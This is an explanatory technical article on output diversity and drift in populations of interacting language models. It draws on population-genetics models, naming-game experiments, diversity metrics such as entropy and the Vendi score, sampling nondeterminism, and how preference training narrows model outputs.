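# Output diversity and drift in populations of interacting language models

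## Language model agents, random drift and selection

Output diversity is the variation among the texts that language models produce. Drift is the change that builds up in those texts when models read, copy and rewrite one another's output. The two are connected when many copies of a model exchange text, because an answer that one copy produced by chance can shape what the next copy produces. Such groups often end in agreement, which may result from luck, from the group magnifying a preference its members had from the start, or from a small push in one direction at every exchange. Population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene variants spread and disappear, has dealt with a similar problem since the 1930s, and researchers who study groups of language models have adopted much of its vocabulary.

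### Models, agents and populations

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A chance draw early in an answer can therefore change the rest of it. Suppose a model is writing a story about a dog and gives the name Max a probability of 0.4 and the name Luna 0.3. If the software draws Luna, that name becomes part of the text the model uses to compute later probabilities, and the rest of the story is about Luna.

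A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to its possible outputs for a given prompt. The temperature setting flattens or sharpens this distribution, and at temperatures above zero the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran their models at a fixed non-zero temperature to imitate everyday use, and sampled each word from a set number of the most probable ones.

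An agent is a language model with its own prompt and memory that can exchange messages with other agents. The memory can be just a text record that software adds to the prompt before each turn. A population is a set of agents whose outputs reach one another, directly or through shared text. Ashery and colleagues built each population from copies of a single model, usually 24 of them. Such copies share the same weights, the numbers set during training, so their output distributions can differ only if their prompts or memories differ. In these experiments, every agent began with the same rules and an empty memory. Differences then arose by chance, through the pairing of agents, the shuffled order of a list in the prompt and the sampling of tokens.

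### In-context learning and the routes between agents

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by text in its prompt, while its weights stay the same. Even one remembered exchange can have a very strong effect. In 10,000 trials by Ashery and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, chose between the letters Q and M with an empty memory and picked M 50.8% of the time. When the memory held one past round, in which the agent had played Q and its partner M, the share of M rose to 95.1%. When the agent had played M and its partner Q, the share fell to 0.5%.

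Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, distinguishes individual from mutual in-context learning. An agent that learns individually uses a fixed source, such as examples a user has pasted into the prompt. When learning is mutual, agents learn from one another's sampled outputs, so the source changes as they learn. One agent's arbitrary choice then serves as evidence for the next agent, whose own output may pass it on.

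One agent's output can reach another by three routes. A direct message enters the recipient's memory and stays there until newer messages push it out. Shared text, such as a forum post or a file in a common folder, can reach any number of agents, including agents that start work long after the author has lost all record of writing it. Both of these routes act through in-context learning. The third route is training data. When developers collect model-written text and train a later model on it, the text affects the new model's weights and therefore the output distribution of every copy, whatever its prompt. The experiments of Tanaka and of Ashery and colleagues concern only direct messages.

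### The copying game

A simple game shows how a group can agree on a word when no member prefers one word over another. Each of N agents holds one word. At each step, a randomly chosen agent replaces its word with that of another randomly chosen agent.

Take four agents, of whom three hold "dax" and one holds "wug". Dax gains a holder only if chance picks the wug-holder, which happens one time in four; this agent must then copy dax, since all the others hold it. Dax loses a holder if chance picks one of its three holders (three times in four) and this agent copies the wug-holder (one time in three). That probability is also one in four. In the remaining half of the cases nothing changes. The balance holds for any numbers. If i of N agents hold a word, both the probability of a gain and the probability of a loss are

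i(N − i) / (N(N − 1)).

The count changes at random, with no tendency to rise or fall. It stops changing only at zero or N, because then no agent has a different word to copy. Fixation is the state in which every agent in a population uses the same option.

Blythe and McKane, in *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics*, give a short argument for the probability that a word takes over. Since gains and losses balance on average, the expected number of holders never changes. In the example, dax starts with three holders, so the expected number at the end is also three. The actual number at the end is either four, with probability p, or zero, so 4p = 3 and dax takes over with probability 0.75. In general, a word that starts with i holders among N agents takes over with probability i/N.

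Krug (2018), in *Population Genetics and Evolution*, reaches the same result by tracing ancestry. If every agent starts with its own word, then after enough copying only one word remains, and all its copies trace back to one original holder. No agent has an advantage, so each has a 1/N chance of being that holder, and the chance that it was one of three given agents is 3/N.

The players in this game always end up agreeing, and chance decides which label they agree on. Wug wins a quarter of the time, although only one player held it at the start and nobody favoured it. This is an example of random drift, which is change caused by sampling noise alone. The statistician Patrick Moran proposed the underlying model in 1958 for a population of fixed size in which, at each step, one individual reproduces and one dies. In his version the same individual may do both, which only adds steps that change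 nothing. A decade later the geneticist Motoo Kimura argued that many mutations have next to no effect on survival and spread by chance. Tanaka calls random drift among language model agents "memetic drift", after "meme", a unit of culture that people pass on. He proves that the i/N rule also holds for agents that replace their whole belief with each message they receive, so a label's probability of winning equals its starting share.

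Linguists had already made the same transfer. Blythe (2011), in *Neutral evolution*, describes a speaker who remembers N utterances that expressed a certain meaning. To express it again, the speaker repeats the wording of one of them, picked at random, and stores the new utterance in place of another. The wordings in the speaker's memory therefore follow Moran's rules. Several other ways of storing utterances, and some networks of many speakers, lead to the same equation, but with change happening at a different speed. Blythe recommends the process as a null model of language change. It describes what researchers should expect when no variant has an advantage, and they should rule it out before they attribute a change to anything else. *Statistical field theory for dialectology* (2025) connects the same rule, adoption in proportion to local frequency, with the voter model, in which each member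 of a network copies its neighbours.

### What a small advantage changes

Now let agents copy dax slightly more readily than wug, so that at every count a gain for dax is 1 + s times as likely as a loss. The number s is the selection coefficient. According to Krug, a word with i holders then takes over with probability

(1 − (1 + s)^−i) / (1 − (1 + s)^−N).

With three holders out of four and an advantage of 10% (s = 0.1), the result is 0.785 instead of 0.75. An observer would need a great many runs to notice. In a larger group the same advantage has far more effect, as the formula shows for a favoured word that starts with half of the agents:

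| Advantage s | 4 agents | 40 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.550 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 0.548 | 0.871 | above 0.999 |

Under selection, a preference rather than chance determines which option spreads. As a rule of thumb, this applies when the preferred option's advantage, s, is much larger than 1/N, where N is the number of agents. A word with a 10% advantage almost always wins from an even start among 400 agents, but among four agents the outcome still depends mostly on chance.

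In a large population, a word with a 10% advantage (s = 0.1) and a single holder takes over with probability s/(1 + s), or one in eleven. Otherwise, it dies out through random drift while it is still rare. When it does take over, it spreads quickly. Krug measures time in population rounds of N copying steps, where N is the number of agents, so each agent copies once per round on average. Among 1,000 agents, his formula gives about 138 rounds for a word with this advantage to spread from one holder to nearly all, while fixation without any advantage takes on the order of 1,000 rounds.

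Copying is hard to classify as either drift or selection when an agent always repeats the most common word in its memory, rather than picking words in proportion to their frequency as in the copying game. Common words then spread merely because they are common. Blythe would generally count this as a form of selection, since use is no longer proportional to frequency. Yet no particular word has an advantage, and if all words start equally common, each is equally likely to win. Chance determines which word leads early, and agents then spread it by following the majority. Rapid agreement is therefore poor evidence that the agents preferred the winning word beforehand.

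### Two meanings of drift

In genetics, "drift" means random change. In the mathematics of random processes, it usually means the steady part of a movement that remains after the noise averages out. *Brownian motion*, a work on the physics of random movement, notes that genetic drift is in this language "actually no drift at all", only a random walk. Tanaka's paper uses both senses. Memetic drift is sampling noise, but in an appendix "drift" is an equation's term for the push from a bias, and "diffusion" is the noise.

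To avoid confusion, "random drift" here keeps its meaning from genetics, and "systematic drift" means change in a consistent direction caused by a bias in how agents update or rewrite what they receive.

The copying game can also show systematic drift if agents make one copying error more often than the other. Suppose agents have no preference about whom to copy, but an agent copying dax writes wug 2% of the time, and an agent copying wug writes dax 1% of the time. Blythe and McKane treat such errors as mutation. In a large population, the share of dax moves towards 0.01/(0.01 + 0.02), or one third, from any starting point. If everyone holds dax at first, about 37% still do after 100 population rounds. Neither word can disappear permanently, because errors reintroduce it.

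Repeated runs help distinguish random drift from systematic drift. Random drift moves separate runs in different directions without changing their average, whereas systematic drift moves the average. Researchers can also remove selection. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrites computer programs without any selection among the results, so any consistent movement must come from the model's own bias in rewriting. That movement is systematic drift, although the paper introduces its design through the literature on genetic drift.

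### The naming game

Most controlled experiments on these questions with language models use some form of the naming game, in which paired agents repeatedly choose a name for something and remember what was chosen. Luc Steels, a researcher in artificial intelligence, published an early version in 1995. In the version of Ashery and colleagues, each interaction follows a few fixed steps:

1. Chance picks two agents from the population.
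2. Each agent receives the rules, its memory and a freshly shuffled list of permitted names, and chooses a name without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points; if not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent's memory records both names, the result and the score, and keeps only the most recent interactions.

In the standard setting, agents chose names from a set of ten letters and had a memory of five interactions. The prompt contained no hint of a wider population, so agents had a reason to match their current partner but not to seek a common name for the group.

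Here, unlike in the copying game, both partners learn from each meeting. The figures for Q and M given above imply that after a first mismatch the two agents usually swap letters, which brings them no closer to agreement. Tanaka's version is closer to plain copying, because one agent speaks, the other listens, and only the listener adds the speaker's label to its memory. There are no points and no correct answer, so any agreement has to come from in-context learning. In both versions, a population round is N interactions in a population of N agents.

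### Four things called diversity

The naming game also helps distinguish four quantities that are all called diversity. Diversity among samples of one model is the spread of its answers to one fixed prompt. An example is the near-even split between Q and M when memory is empty, which exists before any agents have met. Diversity among agents is the spread of names across a population at one moment. In a run that Ashery and colleagues plotted, several letters were about equally popular at first, and then one displaced the rest.

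Diversity among runs is how much the final outcome varies when experimenters restart the same population. With ten letters to choose from, different runs settled on different letters, though some letters won more often than others. With the whole alphabet to choose from, the populations settled on A every time. Diversity among models is how much populations built from different models differ. The letters that won most often also varied from model to model.

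Diversity among agents and diversity among runs can move in opposite directions. If four agents start the copying game with four different words and no preferences, every run ends with all agents using the same word. Yet each word wins a quarter of the runs, so diversity among runs is as high as four words allow. If all agents strongly preferred the same word, a single finished run would look the same, and only repeated runs would show that this word almost always wins.

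## How diversity and drift are measured

Agents in a naming game choose from a fixed list, so experimenters can compute diversity from the share of choices each name receives. When agents write free text, there is no such list. Two research proposals can differ in every sentence and still describe the same idea, so researchers also need a way to compare texts by meaning.

### Entropy and the sum of squares

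Suppose K options have shares p1 to pK, which add up to 1. Their entropy is

H = −(p1 log p1 + … + pK log pK),

with natural logarithms, and with nothing added for an option whose share is zero. Entropy is zero when all choices fall on one option. It reaches its maximum, log K, when all options are equally common. The exponential of the entropy is an effective number of options: three equally common names give exactly 3, and three unequal ones give less.

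Tanaka mainly uses a simpler measure, the sum of the squared shares:

U = p1² + … + pK².

U is the probability that two options drawn independently, each according to the options' shares, are the same. It ranges from 1/K, when the K options are equally common, to 1, when all choices are the same. The table shows both measures for 24 choices among three names.

| Choices | Entropy | Effective number | U |
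|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 1.099 | 3.00 | 0.333 |
| 12, 6, 6 | 1.040 | 2.83 | 0.375 |
| 22, 1, 1 | 0.345 | 1.41 | 0.844 |
| 24, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

Rare options affect entropy more than they affect U. Suppose one name has 90% of the choices. If one other name has the remaining 10%, U is 0.820 and the effective number is 1.38. If ten other names have 1% each, U is almost the same, at 0.811, but the effective number is 1.74. Entropy is therefore the better measure of the loss of rare options.

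Neither measure shows which option is ahead, so experimenters must record the winner separately. Both also fail to distinguish a divided group from an undecided one. If 12 of 24 agents always answer A and the other 12 always answer B, U is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if every agent picks A or B at random. Tanaka separates these cases with a second quantity, the "disagreement energy", which adds up each agent's squared distance from the population's average probabilities. This energy is 12 for the divided group and zero for the undecided one.

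### Why small samples exaggerate agreement

Experimenters usually have to estimate shares from sampled answers. In his main experiments, Tanaka asked every agent for one label per population round and kept these answers out of the agents' memories. An estimate of U from such a sample is too high on average. To see why, pick two answers at random from a sample of n, allowing the same answer to come up twice. With probability 1/n it does, and then the two picks must match. Otherwise they match with probability U. The expected estimate is therefore

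U + (1 − U)/n.

If agents choose among three labels with equal probability, the expected estimate from 24 answers is about 0.361, although the true value is 0.333. With only two answers, the expected estimate is 0.667, which looks like substantial agreement even though the agents have never interacted.

Tanaka studied groups of 2 to 32 agents with one answer per agent, so the error shrinks as the group grows, which affects comparisons between groups. He calls the plotted value a "finite-sample proxy" and relies more on trends across group sizes than on exact values. His threshold for consensus is an estimate of at least 0.9, which requires a unanimous sample in his groups of up to 16 agents but allows one dissenting answer among 24.

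Multiplying the estimate by n, subtracting 1 and dividing by n − 1 removes the error if all agents share one output distribution. If each agent instead has a fixed answer, one answer per agent gives the exact shares, and the correction would introduce an error.

### Counting words

The simplest measure for free text is vocabulary size. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three agents interact for up to 1,000 rounds without a set topic and counted the different words used since the start. This count can never fall, and it grows with the amount of text even when nothing about the writing changes. For example, a program that draws repeatedly from ten equally likely words will produce an average of 6.5 different words in 10 draws and 8.8 in 20.

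*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of agents that wrote research proposals. Its lexical measure is the proportion of three-word sequences that are distinct, with more weight on sequences that are rare elsewhere. This measure detects copied phrases but gives a high score to one idea expressed in many ways. For example, groups without assigned roles repeated phrases the most, but groups of experts from different fields had the narrowest range of meaning.

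### Embeddings and cosine distance

To compare meanings, researchers use a separate model to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers. Developers train these models so that texts with related meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. Both research groups used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which produces 3,072 numbers per text.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings align. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. For example, suppose three texts have the two-dimensional embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The first and second have a similarity of 0.8, so their distance is 0.2. The distance is 0.4 between the second and third and 1 between the first and third, so the mean pairwise distance is about 0.53.

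Two sets of texts can have the same mean pairwise distance but contain different numbers of ideas. Four texts in two identical pairs, with the embeddings of one pair at right angles to those of the other, have a mean cosine distance of 0.67. Four different texts have the same mean distance if the cosine similarity between any two of them is one third.

Chen and colleagues also report the texts' average distance from the mean embedding of the set. This adds little to the mean pairwise distance, because when embeddings have equal length, each measure can be estimated from the other. If the average distance from the mean is d, the mean pairwise distance in a large set is close to 1 − (1 − d)². For groups of junior researchers, d is 0.170, which gives 0.311, the same pairwise distance that they report. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan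 and colleagues (2025) advise organisations to look for convergent evidence from several assessments, but these two measures can't provide it because they determine each other.

### The Vendi score

The Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng proposed, extends the effective number of options to items that are partly alike. It takes three steps:

1. Write the similarities between all n texts in an n-by-n table, with 1 for each text compared with itself.
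2. Divide every entry by n and compute the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the set lies along each of several perpendicular directions. They add up to 1.
3. Treat the eigenvalues as shares, compute their entropy and take the exponential.

For two texts with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 1.38. Two names with shares of 90% and 10% also have an effective number of 1.38. Identical texts score 1, and n texts with zero similarity to one another score n.

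The score distinguishes the two sets of four texts that had the same mean distance. The two identical pairs score 2, while the four equally similar texts score 3.46. The maximum score rises with the number of texts, so scores from sets of different sizes are hard to compare. Kong and colleagues divide by the number of texts, which fixes the maximum at 1, but set size still has some effect. For example, ten copies of one text score 0.1 on this scale, and a hundred copies score 0.01.

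### Movement within and between runs

A conversation also has an order, and Kong and colleagues use it to measure movement. They divide each run into intervals of ten rounds, compute one embedding for each interval and compare these embeddings in three ways:

- Within-run diversity is the cosine distance between an interval and the first interval of the same run.
- Step-to-step movement, which they call "divergence degree", is the distance between an interval and the one before it.
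- Cross-run diversity is the mean pairwise distance between separate runs at the same interval.

They use "semantic collapse" to mean that the range of meaning narrows within a run and the runs differ little from one another, and they state that neither within-run nor cross-run diversity is enough on its own to establish it. For example, a hypothetical run A covers three new subjects after its first interval, each with a similarity of 0.8 to the start and 0.64 to the other two. A hypothetical run B jumps to an unrelated subject and then repeats the same text.

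| | Distance from start | Step-to-step movement | Vendi score of the three later intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.36, 0.36 | 2.05 |
| Run B | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

Run B looks far more diverse when measured by distance from the start, although it has stopped producing anything new. Step-to-step movement reveals the repetition here, but it would stay high in a run that alternated between two fixed texts. Cross-run diversity can also mislead, because it is high for two runs that each repeat a different sentence and for two runs that discuss the same subjects in opposite order.

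Representing each interval with a single embedding averages away any variety within it, so Kong and colleagues also compute a Vendi score from the separate utterances in each interval. Their estimate of cross-run diversity compares pairs of runs, and three runs provide only three pairs. When they increased the number of runs from three to six, the estimate's average standard error fell from 0.066 to 0.033.

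These distances have no direction, so they cannot show whether different runs move the same way, which is a sign of systematic drift. To measure this, Kong and colleagues build axes from pairs of opposites, such as declarative and questioning, and compare positions along them between the first and last 30 rounds. This method detects only shifts along the axes the researchers chose to build.

### Checks against human judgement

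Chen and colleagues asked five doctoral students in AI to pick the set with more diverse research ideas from each of a series of pairs of proposal sets. The students did not know which kind of group had written each set. Each student judged 100 pairs, 25 per topic, which implies that the check covered four of the study's 20 topics. The majority's choice matched the order given by the Vendi score in 87% of comparisons, distance from the mean in 82% and mean pairwise distance in 81%. Guessing would match half the time. The result supports using embeddings to measure diversity in this kind of text, but 100 comparisons are too few to rank the three measures with confidence.

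When groups score close together, their ranking can also depend on the measure and the embedding model. With the OpenAI model, hierarchical groups had a higher Vendi score than groups without roles (6.08 against 5.57) but a lower mean pairwise distance. With another embedding model, the Vendi scores were almost equal, with hierarchical groups slightly lower (4.13 against 4.14). Chen and colleagues say their five group types rank in the same order under both models, but these figures contradict that for this pair.

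To check the distances measured in long conversations, Kong and colleagues had two language models, rather than people, rate how similar 200 pairs of intervals were in meaning. The models did not see the distances. They tended to rate pairs as less similar when the distance was greater, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72, where −1 would be a perfect inverse order. The pairs were drawn from all models and runs together, so the check is weaker evidence about small differences within one conversation.

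Text length can also affect these measurements. Kong and colleagues compared messages from language models with human comments in Reddit discussions. The models' messages were on average 0.327 closer to the first message of their conversation than the human comments were to theirs. Adjusting for message length reduced this gap to 0.209 or 0.250, depending on how the adjustment was made.

A small distance between embeddings can also hide real differences. Two proposals on the same subject may have similar embeddings even if one predicts an increase and the other a decrease. In the experiments of Kong and colleagues, embeddings moved little within runs, but a simple classifier could identify which model had written a late utterance from its embedding.

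Nonsense can make measured diversity too low or too high. When Kong and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 2, Microsoft's Phi-4 produced fragments of unrelated words and its vocabulary grew about 36-fold, yet within-run diversity fell from 0.15 to 0.02 and cross-run diversity from 0.45 to 0.02. Many of the texts expressed no idea at all, so the low distances do not mean that they shared one. In another test, a model trained to give more varied output began to repeat nonsense that differed from run to run, and cross-run diversity rose. In both cases, only reading the transcripts revealed the problem.

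### Neutral baselines

Blythe's null model of language change is a neutral baseline, and Tanaka proposes random drift as the baseline for groups of language models. Without a baseline, the measures above are easy to misread. If four agents start the copying game with two holding each word, U begins at 0.5 and ends at 1 in every run, even though neither word has an advantage. A rise in U therefore shows growing agreement, but it isn't evidence that the agents prefer one word.

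Evidence of a preference between two words has to come from which word wins across repeated runs. With no preference, one word or the other would win at least seven of ten runs 34% of the time, so a seven-to-three split is weak evidence of a preference. One word or the other would win all ten runs only 0.2% of the time.

Vocabulary growth also needs a baseline. Kong and colleagues compare each run with a process that draws words independently, using the word frequencies of the finished run. After 500 rounds, the agents had used 3,572 different words on average, against an expected 3,382. In the last 200 of 1,000 rounds, they introduced 0.70 new words per 100, twice the expected 0.35. Part of this late gap is an artifact of the baseline. A word that appears once in a run has only a 63% chance of appearing when the process draws the same number of words, so by the last round the real count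 must be higher than the expected one. Shuffling the run's own words would avoid this because it changes only their order.

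## How sampling and training make outputs vary, and what narrows them

A model's outputs vary because software draws each token at random, using probabilities learned in training. Training also includes random steps, so two models trained on the same data can differ. The later stages of training usually concentrate probability on fewer answers, and agents built from the same model start with only the variety that remains.

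### Temperature and truncated sampling

For each token that could come next, a model computes a score. The softmax function converts the scores z1 to zK of the K possible tokens into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zi/T) / (exp(z1/T) + … + exp(zK/T)),

where T is the temperature. At T = 1, software uses the model's own probabilities. Any other temperature raises each of them to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, which gives 0.36 and 0.16, or about 0.69 and 0.31 after rescaling. At a temperature of 2, the square roots rescale to about 0.55 and 0.45. The order of the tokens stays the same, and no token's probability falls to exactly zero.

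Small changes in each token's probability have a large effect on a long text. Suppose there are two possible tokens at each of 100 steps, and the more probable one has a probability of 0.95 at a temperature of 1. The chance of drawing the more probable token at every step is 0.6%. At a temperature of 0.5, that chance rises to about 76%, so most runs produce the same text.

Truncated sampling removes unlikely tokens before the draw. In top-p sampling, software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the shortest list from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to add up to 1. With p = 0.9 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, it keeps the first three, whose new probabilities are about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. The fourth token can no longer appear at this step, even if the prompt is repeated many times. Min-p sampling instead drops every token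 whose probability is below a set fraction of the highest one, so it keeps more tokens when none is much more likely than the others.

### Variation at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, where software always takes the most probable token, the same prompt often does not produce the same text every time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traces the variation to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

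Horace He traces differences between a model's responses to the same request to how servers group requests. A server handles several users' requests together, in a batch whose size depends on how busy the server is. For speed, its software splits sums differently for small and large batches, so the same request can produce slightly different token scores at different times of day. If two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one ranks first, and the texts then continue from different words. A common explanation is that parallel processors finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order. He rejects it for this case because the operations that compute a model's output give identical results when the whole batch is identical.

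Horace He asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an openly available model from Alibaba, for 1,000 answers about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature zero, each 1,000 tokens long. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The number of distinct texts is therefore a poor measure of differences in meaning. But in a population, even one changed word can enter another agent's memory, so setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee that repeated runs will match.

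When He replaced the relevant operations with versions that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed generation. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first consistent version and 42 with an improved one.

### Variation between training runs

Before training, software sets a model's weights to random numbers and shuffles the training texts. A seed, the number that starts the random number generator, determines both. Researchers can measure the effect of chance by repeating training with different seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) did this for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It added 45 training runs to Pythia, a family of open models, bringing the total to ten runs at each of five model sizes. It compared task performance, internal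 representations and how the weights changed during training, and found the results largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

Arbitrary preferences may vary between models even when performance is stable. Two models can score equally well on every test while one slightly favours the letter Q and the other M, and such a preference may determine which name a population adopts. *PolyPythias* also does not cover the stages after pretraining, where chance can introduce further differences.

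In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Only sampled outputs can receive a score. Suppose a simple rule moves the probability of each sampled answer a tenth of the way towards 1, and two equally good answers start at 0.5 each. After one sample, the sampled answer is at 0.55 and the other at 0.45. Each answer's expected probability never changes, like the expected number of holders in the copying game, but repeated updates bring one answer close to 1. This is random drift within a single model's training, and another seed could favour the other answer. Practical methods limit this drift, for instance by subtracting the average score so that answers with equal scores cause no change.

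Rounding can also affect this stage, because it can make the software that samples outputs and the software that updates the weights compute slightly different probabilities. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems in three ways. The reward collapsed partway through training without any correction for the mismatch, but not when the researchers applied a statistical correction or made the two computations identical. They ran each version only once, so the results show that rounding can matter but not how often it does.

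### How reward training concentrates probability

Post-training turns a pretrained text predictor, called a base model, into an assistant in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers then commonly use preference data, which records how people rate or compare answers. In one common method, they train a reward model to predict these judgements, then train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model.

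For one prompt, let q(y) be the probability of answer y under the reference model, p(y) its probability under the new model, and r(y) its reward. Training maximises

sum of p(y) r(y) − β × sum of p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)),

with both sums taken over all answers. The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

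To find the best p, define a third distribution, p*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it into the objective gives

β log Z − β × (KL divergence of p from p*).

Only the second term depends on p, and it is zero exactly when p equals p*. The optimum is therefore p*, the reference distribution multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled to sum to 1.

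If two answers have the same reward, their probabilities are multiplied by the same number, so their ratio stays as it was in the reference model. But even a small difference in reward can have a large effect. With β = 0.05, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds relative to the other by e², or about 7.4, so two equally likely answers end up with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Errors in a reward model can therefore narrow output even when people like both answers equally.

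Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for such errors by comparing scores from six reward models with human ratings of 750 answers to open-ended requests, using 25 ratings per answer. The scores followed the human ratings less closely among answers that people had rated similarly. Any scorer would show some of this decline, because the differences between those answers' average ratings are small and largely noise. The result is consistent with reward models ranking equally good answers arbitrarily, but it doesn't show how strongly they do so.

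### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a more systematic cause. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters therefore favour familiar wording, the reward will contain a term for it. The proposal uses the base model's probability for a text as the measure of familiarity and the same base model as the reference:

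r(y) = true quality of y + α log q(y).

The number α is the strength of the bias. Inserting this reward into the optimum gives

p*(y) ∝ q(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β).

Any positive α raises the reference probability to a power above 1. Suppose three equally good answers have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, so the power is 3. Cubing gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and rescaling gives about 0.77, 0.17 and 0.05. The most familiar answer gains 27 percentage points although it is no better than the others. Researchers call this concentration on one or a few typical outputs mode collapse.

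Cubing resembles sampling at a temperature of one third, but it acts on whole answers, whereas temperature acts on one token at a time. A higher temperature may therefore fail to restore the original distribution. Suppose a model writes one of ten dog stories, each with a probability of 6%, or a single cat story, with a probability of 40%. If training squares and rescales these probabilities, the cat story's probability rises to 82%. If each story's first word is "dog" or "cat", sampling at temperature 2 lowers that probability only to 68%.

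Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, but raters still tended to find the more probable one more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5 Base.

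Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Clearer writing may be both more probable and more helpful, so the estimate may include some real quality. The figure of 0.57 also cannot be used directly in the formula, because the test measured log probability per token and the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. The data support a positive α in these ratings but do not determine the resulting power.

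### At which stage the variety disappears

If biased ratings were the main cause, most of the loss of diversity should occur when training on preferences begins. Zhang and colleagues measured diversity in poems from versions of Tulu-3, a 70-billion-parameter model, released at several stages of training. Their score is the mean pairwise cosine distance as a percentage, with negative similarities counted as zero.

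| Stage | Diversity of poems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8% |
| After training on preference pairs | 10.8% |

Preference training halved the score, as expected from familiarity bias. But the score fell by more percentage points earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, which uses no ratings. Familiarity bias could explain that drop only if people or models with the same bias selected the example answers. Some of the base model's variety may also have been of little use, because base models follow instructions poorly and can wander from the task.

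Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared research proposals from different single models. Models with more training towards human preferences produced a narrower range of ideas, of about the same quality. Because these models also differ in many other ways, this is weaker evidence about the cause than a comparison of successive versions of one model. Together, the two studies support the claim that post-training narrows output, but how much of the narrowing is due to familiarity bias remains unknown.

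### Repetition within a model and likeness between models

Jiang and colleagues ran the largest study of repetition. They extracted about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and chose 100 for testing. They had more than 70 models answer each request 50 times, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. In 79% of model-request pairs, the average cosine similarity between answers was above 0.8. Randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

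Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarity ranging from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. It was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from a Chinese and an American developer. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models from Alibaba gave the same answer word for word. Another test pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to each request and picked out the 50 most similar, which came from about eight models on average.

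Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to the original study's baseline. Answers to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ, so they will be more similar than answers to unrelated requests. They therefore used the study's data to compare answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. The median similarity was 0.72 when they identified different ideas by clustering the embeddings, and 0.70 when they had a language model label the texts.

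Two different ideas on the same subject thus have a similarity of roughly 0.7. Even at the stricter threshold of 0.8, 32% of the pairs from different clusters and 20% of the pairs with different labels scored higher. The original study reported that 61.2% of all pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, measured with min-p sampling at temperature 2. That is about two to three times as many, a far smaller excess than in the comparison with unrelated requests. A revised text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

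The count of eight models also needs a comparison. If every model's answers formed a separate group, the 50 most similar answers would all come from one model. If the models were indistinguishable, a random draw of 50 answers would include about 22 of the 25 models. Eight lies between these values, but the study does not estimate the count for independent writers.

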